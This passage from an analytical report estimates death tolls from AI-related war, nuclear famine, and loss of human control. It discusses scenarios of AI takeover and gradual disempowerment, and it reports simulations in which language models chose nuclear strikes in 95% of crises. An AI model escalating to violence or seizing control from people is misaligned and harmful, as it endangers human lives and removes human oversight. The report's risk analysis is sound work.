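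The history of nuclear programmes gives the critics some support. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s, but never did. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China can. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to discourage attacks further by making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive one.

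### Fear of losing the nuclear deterrent

Nuclear deterrence depends on a *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could remove this ability by tracking submarines, finding mobile launchers or making missile defences work. A government that expected to lose its second strike might use its weapons while it still could. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that such a government could feel an "imperative to strike first".

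The political scientist James Fearon replies in the same collection that AGI is very unlikely to make a nuclear attack safe for the attacker. The attacker would have to destroy almost every enemy weapon on the first attempt, without having tested the whole operation. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its plans at random. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop small bombs that the defender's agents had already smuggled into the attacker's cities. Fearon concludes that AGI would not let one nuclear power safely invade another.

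This argument is convincing about what AI can do to nuclear weapons, but leaders act on what they believe. As Mueller points out, a government could start a war because it feared a first strike that no AI could carry out. Specialists surveyed in 2024 didn't seem very worried about one version of this danger. The median respondent in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) would not have changed their forecast of nuclear catastrophe on learning that missile submarines would become easier to detect.

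### Taiwan's chip factories

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island as its territory. The median expert in the 2024 survey gave a 25% chance that China would invade by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 19%. Both groups said an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. One member of Samotsvety attributed nearly all the risk of a third world war to a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan.

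China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, so it is easy to exaggerate AI's part in a war over the island. Mueller cites such a war as an example of a conflict that AI would not primarily cause, although each side might attack the other's AI industry once it began. The chip factories could make an invasion less likely, since fighting might destroy chips and equipment that China wants.

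### Less time to decide

In simulated crises run by researchers at King's College London, language models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time. According to AI Frontiers, the results are probably a poor guide to real crises, because no leader would hand over such a decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and American law calls for a human to be involved.

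AI Frontiers is more concerned about how much time humans will have to decide. New hypersonic weapons use AI to steer around sensors and defences, so the target country detects them later. Leaders have usually had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response, and these weapons could leave them less than ten. People under pressure tend to settle on the first idea suggested. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days, but had time to reject them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also warns that AI may leave less time to respond and make failures harder to fix.

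In 2025, analysts at the research organisation RAND examined six possible paths to war, including accidents and bad advice from AI. They think none of the six is likely to cause a major war directly, because leaders usually try to contain a crisis, nuclear weapons discourage attacks, and humans still supervise the machines. Mueller, one of the analysts, argues elsewhere that there is strong historical evidence against the idea that wars start by accident. But that evidence comes largely from crises in which leaders had days or weeks to think, so it is less reassuring about a crisis that lasts ten minutes.

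### The toll of a conventional war

The two world wars give a rough idea of how many people a long war between great powers could kill without nuclear weapons (almost all of the deaths in the second came before Hiroshima). The First World War killed around 17 million people, a little under 1% of the world's population. Williams and colleagues put the toll of the Second World War at about 80 million, or roughly 3.5%. The same shares of today's 8 billion people would be about 75 million and 280 million.

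Wars vary enormously in size, and most are far smaller than these. Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, studied 95 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, their sizes fit the Pareto distribution described in the last section, with an exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.53. The chance that a war of at least that size kills as many soldiers as the Second World War did, about 16.6 million, is then

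$$\left(\frac{7{,}061}{16.6\text{ million}}\right)^{0.53}\approx 1.6\%.$$

This probability is small for any single war but not over a century of wars. The exponent is also low enough that the average toll depends on the largest possible war, as with epidemics. Clauset's figures leave out civilians, who made up most of the dead in the Second World War.

Great powers have rarely fought each other since 1945, and researchers disagree about whether this is progress or luck. Clauset calculated that the calm would have to last roughly another century before it was statistically distinguishable from luck. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller found no decline in the tendency of wars to escalate. But in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Cunen, Hjort and Nygård examined wars of all sizes and found signs of a change for the better around 1950.

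None of this work can show how a war between the United States and China would go. The period Clauset studied includes only one war between two nuclear-armed countries, the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan, which stayed small. Nuclear weapons might keep the next such war small too, because both sides would be afraid to escalate, but they could also make a war that did escalate much worse than any in the data.

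### A few nuclear weapons

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people. A limited nuclear war today could kill far more, depending on the number of weapons and whether they hit cities. Researchers at Nagasaki University estimated in 2023 that a war over Taiwan in which the United States and China used 24 nuclear weapons would soon kill about 2.6 million people. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) estimated that if India and Pakistan attacked each other's cities with a total of 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, the explosions and fires would kill 27 million people, rising to 164 million with 500 larger weapons.

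The highest of these figures for direct deaths in a nuclear war is about 2% of humanity, a smaller share than died in the Second World War. But Xia and colleagues were mainly interested in the people who would starve afterwards.

### Famine after a nuclear war

If burning cities produce hot enough fires, their soot rises into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out, and it can block sunlight for years. Xia and colleagues modelled six amounts of soot, from 5 million tonnes for the smallest war between India and Pakistan to 150 million tonnes for a war between the United States and Russia. They fed the resulting weather into models of four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and of ocean fish. In the worst case, the crops produce about 90% fewer calories within three or four years.

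To estimate deaths from the lost food, Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food and that stored food runs out in the first year. They also assumed that people eat half of the grain farmers would normally feed to animals, and that each country gives as many of its people as possible just enough to survive, 1,911 kilocalories a day, while everyone else starves.

| Weapons used on cities | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine by the end of the second year |
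|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (India and Pakistan) | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 (India and Pakistan) | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 (United States and Russia) | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The study uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so the last row means that about 80% of humanity starves. Some of its assumptions make the toll too high, because farmers could switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, people could eat seaweed, and countries with food to spare might keep exporting it. But the study also assumes that farms still have fuel and fertiliser and that governments share out food with perfect efficiency, and neither seems likely after a nuclear war.

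Luisa Rodriguez, who reviewed the evidence in 2019, reached a similar figure. According to Shulman and Thornley, Rodriguez estimates that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation. Shulman's own estimate is still in the billions, but it is lower because Shulman thinks that soot is less likely to cause a severe nuclear winter, that the two countries would use fewer warheads on average, and that emergency measures would be more likely to prevent mass starvation.

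Some scientists doubt that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. Russell Seitz, a physicist and long-standing critic of the theory, published a letter in *Nature* in 2011 titled *Nuclear Winter Was and Is Debatable*. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fire after a nuclear explosion and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. They concluded that a war with 100 small weapons would have little effect on the climate. Researchers who expect a nuclear winter objected that the simulated area, based on an American suburb, contained much less to burn than a dense Asian city.

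In later work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Wagman and colleagues (2020) found that soot stays low if a city has little fuel per square metre but reaches the upper atmosphere if it has a lot, so both sides could be right about different cities. The criticism is also strongest for small wars. Reisner and colleagues modelled 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, and their result doesn't show that 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons would be harmless to the climate.

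A bigger problem for a war over AI is that the best-known estimates don't concern the United States and China. AI Frontiers gives China's arsenal as about 600 warheads and America's as 3,700. Even if the two countries fired everything, they would use slightly fewer weapons than the 4,400 in the worst case, and they would aim many at military targets instead of cities. Unless Russia joined in, the 500-weapon case, with 2.5 billion deaths from famine, may be a closer match, although American and Chinese cities would burn differently from the Indian and Pakistani cities in that case. Extinction looks very unlikely in any of these cases. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which The Sociable quotes, found "no plausible way" for AI to cause it through nuclear war.

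### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

Williams and colleagues' survey is the largest attempt so far to get probabilities from nuclear specialists. Working for the Forecasting Research Institute and a partner organisation, they recruited 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of 401 members of the American public gave 10%.

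The experts disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. The more worried participants pointed to wars and tensions between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. The less worried ones stressed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some also thought that 10 million deaths would require a large attack on major cities, which they considered unlikely even if somebody used a nuclear weapon.

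The threshold of 10 million is about 0.1% of humanity. The experts' 5% would mean 500,000 expected deaths if every such catastrophe killed exactly that many people, and 275 million if every one killed 5.5 billion. Superforecasters in an earlier tournament considered a much larger event, in which nuclear weapons reduce the population by at least 10%. They gave it a median probability of about 1.8% by 2050, almost twice what the 2024 group gave the smaller event by 2045. The groups, dates and deadlines were different, but five extra years can hardly explain why killing 800 million people was rated more likely than killing 10 million. Estimates of such small probabilities evidently depend a great deal on who is asked and how.

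### A death fraction for the whole war

The three levels of war can be combined into one death fraction. Let $q$ be the chance that a war between great powers turns nuclear, and $r$ the chance that it then becomes a full exchange. If a conventional war kills a fraction $f_c$ of humanity, a limited nuclear war $f_l$ and a full exchange $f_n$, the expected fraction is

$$f=(1-q)\,f_c+q\,\big[(1-r)\,f_l+r\,f_n\big].$$

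No published forecast supplies all of these inputs, so the following values are illustrations. Suppose that a conventional war kills 1% of humanity, about as many as the First World War, and a limited nuclear war kills 2%. A full exchange kills 2.5 billion of 8 billion people, or 31%. One war in five turns nuclear, and a quarter of those become full exchanges. Then

$$f=0.80\times0.01+0.15\times0.02+0.05\times0.31\approx 0.027,$$

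which is about 213 million deaths. Full exchanges make up only one war in twenty but account for nearly three-fifths of the expected deaths.

The next table varies the chance of nuclear use and the severity of the famine, and leaves the other inputs alone.

| Chance that the war turns nuclear | Full exchange, no famine (400 million die) | Moderate famine (2.5 billion die) | Severe famine (5.5 billion die) |
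|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 9.8% |

The result ranges from 1.1% to 9.8%. The dispute about nuclear winter changes the death fraction by less than a percentage point in the top row, where nuclear use is unlikely, but fivefold in the bottom row. The chance of escalation is just as important. If half of nuclear wars became full exchanges instead of a quarter, the central figure would rise from 2.7% to 4.1%. Assuming that the war kills everyone would overstate the toll at least tenfold in every cell of the table.

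The 2024 survey gives a rough idea of which row is most realistic. Participants said how much their forecast of nuclear catastrophe would change if fighting between China and the United States killed at least 500 people by 2030. The median expert would multiply it by 1.8, from 5% to 9%, and the median superforecaster would double it, from 1% to 2%. The fighting adds about 4 percentage points for the experts and 1 for the superforecasters, compared with the risk without such fighting implied by the survey's other answers.

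Even the limited nuclear war in this example kills 160 million people, far more than the survey's threshold of 10 million, so these figures correspond to the chance that the war turns nuclear. The experts' 4 points are close to the 5% in the table's top row, and the superforecasters' 1 point is well below it. With a 4% chance of nuclear use and a moderate famine, the death fraction is about 1.3%, half the central figure. This comparison is crude because it combines medians from different questions, and only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters answered this one. A clash with 500 deaths might also be over in a day, and a full-scale war between the two countries would be more likely to turn nuclear.

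### How much of the toll to attribute to AI

Great powers could fight each other even if nobody had invented AI, so only the added deaths count, as they do for attacks. If AI changes the probability of war from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and the death fraction from $f_0$ to $f_1$, the deaths it adds in a world of $N$ people are

$$D_{\text{AI}}=N\,(p_1 f_1-p_0 f_0).$$

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the chance of a great-power war over the next twenty years is 15% without AI and 18% with it. At the central death fraction of 2.7%, an 18% chance of war means about 38 million expected deaths. AI adds only 3 percentage points of that chance, or 6.4 million deaths. Suppose AI also makes nuclear use more likely, so that 20% of wars turn nuclear instead of 15%. The death fraction without AI would then be 2.2%, and AI would add about 11 million deaths. Nearly half of these would come from AI making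 nuclear use more likely in wars that would have happened anyway.

AI could also make war less likely. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments don't know what their rivals can do. AGI itself might help them predict each other's behaviour and avoid misunderstandings. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defender in conventional fighting, which should discourage invasions. If these effects were strong enough, AI would add no deaths from war and might prevent some. Brundage expects the opposite, at least during the race, because competition encourages governments and companies to neglect safety.

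The 2024 survey suggests that the largest nuclear dangers come from conflicts other than the rivalry that AI affects most. The median expert attributed only 10% to 15% of the risk of nuclear catastrophe to conflict between China and the United States, depending on whether the expert had chosen to answer detailed questions about that rivalry. That is 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points of the 5% risk. Even if AI caused all of that risk and a catastrophe killed 2.5 billion people, AI would add about 12 to 19 million expected deaths by 2045. AI could also make a war between Russia and NATO more likely.

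The survey's 5% already includes any wars over AI that the experts thought of. Adding a separate estimate of nuclear deaths from AI to a total for nuclear war would therefore count some victims twice. If 1 of the 5 percentage points came from AI (an invented share), the sum would be 6% instead of 5%. With 2.5 billion deaths per war, the extra point would overstate expected deaths by 25 million.

Adding Samotsvety's forecasts together could also count some disasters twice. The group gave a 23% chance that war would kill more than a million people in at least one year of the following decade, and a 10% chance that AI would. One forecaster's estimate for AI explicitly included wars fought with AI, and another thought superintelligence was a large part of the reason to expect a war. The two figures add up to 33%, but if every AI disaster were also a war, the chance of either would be only 23%.

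Shulman and Thornley's sum of Ord's figures, 10% for AI and 5% for nuclear war, probably avoids most double counting, because the 10% covers only existential catastrophes and so leaves out any nuclear war from which humanity recovers. Raising the 10% to include AI disasters that kill billions without ending humanity's prospects would bring the double counting back, since some of those disasters would be nuclear wars that the 5% may already include. Shulman and Thornley say in a note that most nuclear risk might come from new technologies that make a country doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and AI is an obvious candidate.

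The simplest solution is to count each war under only one heading. Wars that would have happened without AI stay under conventional or nuclear war, and the rest move to AI. Estimates of lives saved can also involve double counting. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear-armed countries would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25%. If an agreement to slow the AI race cut the remaining risk by another 25%, the two together would remove about 44% of the original risk, not 50%, because the network would already have prevented some of the wars that the agreement would prevent.

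## Loss of human control without killing

Humanity could permanently lose control of its future to AI systems, or to a few people who command them, without anyone dying. It is not obvious how to count this in a sum of expected deaths. Depending on the scoring method, a loss of control affecting 8 billion people counts as zero deaths or as the equivalent of 272 billion.

### Gradual disempowerment

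Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence could disappear without any AI seizing power. If AI does most work more cheaply than people can, wages fall and people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A state that gets its revenue from automated industry has less reason to listen to voters. Each loss of influence makes the others harder to reverse, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy.

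David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if developers learned to align AI with particular people or groups. Civilisation as a whole might still drift towards something nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but their quality of life need not fall, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs and humanity might eventually die out. The death toll of gradual disempowerment could therefore range from zero to everyone.

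Sienicki and Sienicki's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people keep losing power. A slow decline gives people time to respond, for instance by taxing automated companies and paying everyone an income. The paper also stresses that handing decisions to AI doesn't permanently disempower people as long as they have a realistic way to take those decisions back. The danger is that they might wait until strikes, votes and boycotts no longer work.

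### A seizure of power by a few people

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a small group could take power with far fewer helpers, and then use the same systems to find and suppress opponents. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as an existential catastrophe, however few people it kills.

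Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That would be much less extreme than a permanent global seizure of power, because it would involve only two more countries and authoritarian governments often fall.

A human ruler wouldn't necessarily be kinder than a machine. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), an admittedly rough research note, argues that future AI systems will on average live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person. People who seize power are probably worse than average by those standards. But a human ruler would probably want the species to survive, so extinction is less likely under a dictator than under an indifferent AI.

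### Rule by AI systems that keep people alive

Greenblatt's estimate that an AI takeover kills half of humanity is an average that includes takeovers in which nearly everyone lives. How well the survivors live depends on what they have lost. Bales distinguishes three possibilities in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over what people do. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build a good life for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation.

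A population disempowered by AI might keep its homes, families and hobbies, and its members might barely notice a change, since few people influence the direction of civilisation today. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. Bales also leaves open whether some disempowerment might be desirable, for example if a cruel dictator, rather than a democracy, lost control of a country to AI.

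### One survey question for two outcomes

The most widely quoted survey of AI researchers doesn't separate loss of control without killing from mass death. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the results in a journal under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", which makes it very easy to multiply 5% by the world's population and mistake the result for an expected death toll.

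As with the 2022 survey, the answers don't show how much of the 5% is extinction, so the expected deaths could be anywhere from almost none to 400 million. The word "similarly" adds to the uncertainty because some respondents may have counted any permanent loss of control, and others only a loss about as bad as extinction.

The answers depended heavily on the question's wording. In a second version, 661 other researchers estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. That probability should be no higher than the 5% given for AI advances in general, because a failure of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome. A third version added a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5%.

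Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 tournament that asked about extinction alone, in which the median AI expert gave 3% by 2100. Subtracting this from 5% leaves 2%, but that isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of disempowerment. The two figures come from different people answering about different periods, and the difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference.

Other researchers have reused the merged question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a slightly adapted version beforehand, with a mean of 50.5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the original wording to 241 AI models, whose median answer was 10%. When required to choose the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of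 answers. Kauk didn't ask how many people would die, so the answers can't be converted into deaths by multiplying 10% by 8 billion.

In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their comments show that they read the question differently. One put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment was a significant possibility that might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. That respondent might not have counted an outcome in which everyone alive today had died.

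### Counting only deaths

The simplest approach is to count a loss of control that kills nobody as zero deaths. This fits the ordinary meaning of a death toll and requires no guess about how people would feel. It also implies that someone who cares only about deaths should spend nothing to prevent a permanent, nonlethal dictatorship, which is a good reason to consider other harms too.

A death toll of zero has to mean zero extra deaths, because about 170,000 people already die every day by Bostrom's figure, or roughly 62 million a year. If the AIs in control improved medicine enough to cut this by a tenth, the toll would be minus 6.2 million a year.

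The toll could also be well above zero, because people without power are easier to starve, imprison or neglect. *Absolute* disempowerment would kill people almost by definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive. A second method of scoring therefore estimates deaths from repression, famine and neglect. The obvious evidence for it is the record of twentieth-century dictatorships. The figures in this table are approximate, and historians still dispute several of them.

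| Episode | Deaths | Share of the population | The same share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1975–79 | 1.5–2 million | 19–26% | 1.5–2.1 billion |
| Famine in China, 1959–61 | 15–45 million | 2–7% | 180–550 million |
| Soviet famine, 1932–33 | 5.5–8.7 million | 3–5% | 280–440 million |
| Executions in Stalin's Great Terror, 1937–38 | About 680,000 | 0.4% | 33 million |
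| Deaths at the Berlin Wall, 1961–89 | At least 140 | 0.0008% of East Germans | 66,000 |

The Berlin Wall figure excludes people who died in East German prisons or elsewhere on the border, but the total death toll was still tiny next to Cambodia's. East Germany kept its people under intense surveillance for decades without killing many of them. Most dictatorships are more like East Germany than the Khmer Rouge, so an average of the famous atrocities would be much too high an estimate for a typical dictatorship.

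Suppose, with invented probabilities, that one loss of control in ten leads to a famine that kills 5% of people, one in a hundred leads to slaughter on the Cambodian scale, and the rest kill almost nobody. With 21% for Cambodia, the death fraction is

$$0.10\times0.05+0.01\times0.21=0.0071,$$

or about 57 million deaths.

Estimates based on history might be too low. The rulers in the table needed people to farm, work and fight, which limited how many they could lose. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state run by AI may lack such limits. Such a state could also last far longer than the four years of the Khmer Rouge, which would give it many more chances to kill people.

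On the other hand, the Chinese and Soviet famines happened in poor countries whose governments took grain from farmers. An economy run by advanced AI could probably feed everyone with a tiny part of its output. Billions would then starve only if the rulers were hostile or remarkably careless. This resembles the earlier dispute about whether an AI would make a small sacrifice to spare us, except that here the rulers may be human.

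Greenblatt's 50% already averages over takeovers of every severity, so adding a separate toll for takeovers with survivors would count some victims twice. The figures above are suitable only for a loss of control that the takeover estimate excludes, such as gradual disempowerment or a human dictatorship.

### Death-equivalents

People can lose a great deal without dying, and health economists have a way to measure such losses. They give a year in full health a weight of 1 and a year in worse health a lower weight. The same method can turn lost freedom into *death-equivalents*, the number of deaths that would destroy as much wellbeing. Suppose that all 8 billion people lose 20% of their wellbeing for 40 years. The loss is

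$$8\text{ billion}\times0.20\times40=64\text{ billion life-years}.$$

If a typical death costs 40 years of life, dividing by 40 gives 1.6 billion death-equivalents.

The 40 years cancel out because the loss lasts for the rest of everyone's life, so the result is 20% of 8 billion, or 1.6 billion, whatever the life expectancy. If people regained control after ten years, the total would fall to 400 million.

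The estimate therefore depends entirely on the 20%, which is an invented figure. One way to make it concrete is to ask people what risk of death they would take to avoid AI rule. Someone who would lose 20% of the value of their remaining life should be indifferent between living under AI rule and taking a one-in-five chance of immediate death to stay free. Many people would refuse that gamble, at least if AI rule were comfortable. Others would accept much worse odds, as rebels against dictators have often done.

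Outsiders may also overestimate how much people lose. In a study that Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which implies that ill health made the year no more than about 8% less valuable to them. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated their reluctance to give up time. If losing political control were no worse than that, the 1.6 billion would fall to about 670 million. But ill health isn't the same as subjection, and people's contentment under AI rule might be poor evidence that they were well off because, as Bales notes, AI systems could shape what people believe and want.

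A uniform 20% is also doubtful because the loss would vary from person to person. Many people already live under governments they can't vote out, and some of them might gain from a change of ruler. Others would lose more than political influence. Grey and Segerie describe a future in which people are safe and comfortable but have no sense of purpose, because AI does everything meaningful better than they can. A scientist might suffer more from this than someone who had always disliked their job.

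Death-equivalents differ from deaths even if the weight used to convert lost wellbeing into deaths is exactly right. If 8 billion people each lose a fifth of their wellbeing, the loss counts as 1.6 billion deaths, but nobody is bereaved, and a later generation might still overthrow the regime, whereas deaths can't be reversed. Grey and Segerie reproduce a scale on which death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life both count as "crushing", the worst category. That may be right for life in a torture state, but a 20% loss is far too small to qualify.

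### The longer lives that AI might have brought

A fourth method compares disempowerment with the best alternative instead of with life today. If well-run AI would have extended everyone's life, then a bad outcome costs them those extra years. With Bostrom's assumption of a 1,400-year life expectancy instead of 40, the loss is 1,360 years per person:

$$\frac{8\text{ billion}\times1360}{40}=272\text{ billion death-equivalents}.$$

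This is 34 times the number of people alive, and it outweighs every other consideration. Immediate extinction would come to 280 billion, only about 3% more, so deaths hardly affect the result. The same is true in Bostrom's launch model when the survivors have ordinary lifespans.

The total is also extremely sensitive to how much longer people would have lived. Bostrom considers a more modest case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, and with that figure the loss falls to 4 billion death-equivalents. Discounting has an equally dramatic effect. Assume a constant yearly risk of death and a discount rate of 3%, which the paper also uses. A life expectancy of 40 years is then worth

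$$\frac{1}{0.03+1/40}\approx18.2$$

discounted years, and one of 1,400 years is worth about 32.6. Missing the longer life costs 14.4 discounted years, roughly four-fifths as much as dying now, so the loss for 8 billion people is about 6.3 billion death-equivalents instead of 272 billion. The earlier figure of 1.6 billion for lost wellbeing stays the same under this discount rate, because discounting shrinks the loss and the value of a life in equal proportion.

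The choice of baseline is a deeper problem. If missing out on life extension counts as a harm, then a permanent ban on superintelligence causes the same 272 billion death-equivalents as a tyranny whose subjects live ordinary lifespans. Someone deciding when or whether to build superintelligence should consider the missed benefits, as Bostrom does. But the loss of those benefits is not part of a catastrophe's death toll, just as people who died before the discovery of penicillin were not victims of whoever failed to discover it sooner.

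People may still get the benefits they were expected to miss, since AI rulers that keep them alive could also give them better medicine. Suppose that AI systems take control, and that people live another 60 years instead of 40 but enjoy each year 20% less. Each person then has the equivalent of 48 good years, a gain of 8. The gain across 8 billion people is 64 billion life-years, so the toll is minus 1.6 billion death-equivalents. A critic of AI rule could reply that 20% is too low, and no existing measurement would settle the disagreement.

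### Reporting deaths and lost autonomy separately

The table applies the four methods to the same event and multiplies each result by a 2.5% probability. This is half of the merged survey's median, on the assumption that the other half is the probability of extinction. The extinction half contributes 200 million expected deaths, because everyone dies in that case.

| Method | Toll if control is lost | Expected toll at 2.5% |
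|---|---|---|
| Zero deaths | 0 | 0 |
| Repression, famine and neglect, with the invented mix | 57 million deaths | 1.4 million |
| A 20% loss of wellbeing for life | 1.6 billion death-equivalents | 40 million |
| Missed life extension, undiscounted | 272 billion death-equivalents | 6.8 billion |

Only the top two rows contain deaths, and adding either of the others to a death toll makes the total impossible to interpret. A reader who sees "240 million" can't tell that 200 million are people who might die and 40 million represent a loss of freedom, converted to deaths at a rate the analyst made up.

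A single score can also hide killing. If a regime killed 1.6 billion people who each had 40 years left to live, and gave the other 6.4 billion ten extra years each, the dead would lose 64 billion life-years and the survivors would gain 64 billion, for a net toll of zero. Reporting deaths and loss of control separately would show 1.6 billion deaths and billions of people living under rulers they can't remove.

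The measures against the two harms differ as well. Stockpiles of food and vaccines save lives in a famine or a pandemic but do little to stop a coup. Mass surveillance might prevent a biological attack but also make a dictatorship easier to establish. Combining both effects into one number hides this trade-off in the choice of weight. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, collapse and disempowerment as separate endpoints because preventing one doesn't show that people are safe from the others.

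Future surveys could easily distinguish loss of control from death by asking for the probability that humans permanently lose control, the share of people who would die within ten years if that happened, and the chance that the survivors could regain control. The answers would still be guesses, but a reader could multiply the share who die by the population to estimate deaths without counting people who were alive but powerless.

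The main objection to separate reporting is that funders still have to choose between projects, and they may favor one with a death toll over one with a description of lost freedom simply because it has a number. Analysts can avoid this by showing how much weight lost autonomy would need to change the decision. Suppose one project lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and another lowers the risk of a loss of control without deaths by 0.5 points. The first saves an expected 8 million lives, and the second spares an expected 40 million people from living without control. The second is therefore the better choice only for someone who thinks that such a life loses more than a fifth of its value.

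## Forecasts that ask how many people would die

Most surveys about AI catastrophe don't specify a death toll, but a few include one in the question, such as a million deaths, a tenth of humanity or everyone. When the same people give probabilities for two sizes of disaster, their answers imply a minimum for the fraction of people who would die.

### Wave 9 of the expert panel

The newest forecasts of this kind come from a panel of 339 AI experts who answer questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In Wave 9 of the survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also questioned superforecasters and members of the public.

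The main question defined a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than one in ten of the people alive at the start of that period. Participants estimated the probability of a catastrophe from any cause and of one directly caused by AI. They also gave forecasts for a scenario of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

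| Median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid.

Taken literally, the 10% includes people who would have died anyway. About 62 million people die in an ordinary year, or 310 million in five years, which is nearly 4% of humanity, so a disaster that killed another 6% or so would bring the total to 10%. Most participants probably took the 10% to mean only victims of the catastrophe, and the calculations below are based on that reading.

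Because the question has only one threshold, a catastrophe that meets it could kill anywhere from 10% to 100% of people. The experts' 5% probability by 2100 could therefore mean between 40 million and 400 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. Some participants doubted that a disaster would ever kill as many as 10% of people, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first.

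In Wave 9, experts also gave the 62% chance, mentioned earlier, of an AI disaster causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such a disaster, if it happens, will happen by 2035. These forecasts can't be converted into deaths because property damage alone is enough to qualify.

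In a late-2025 study, 272 AI experts considered 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them (University of Queensland, 2026). "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so this study also doesn't give a forecast of deaths alone.

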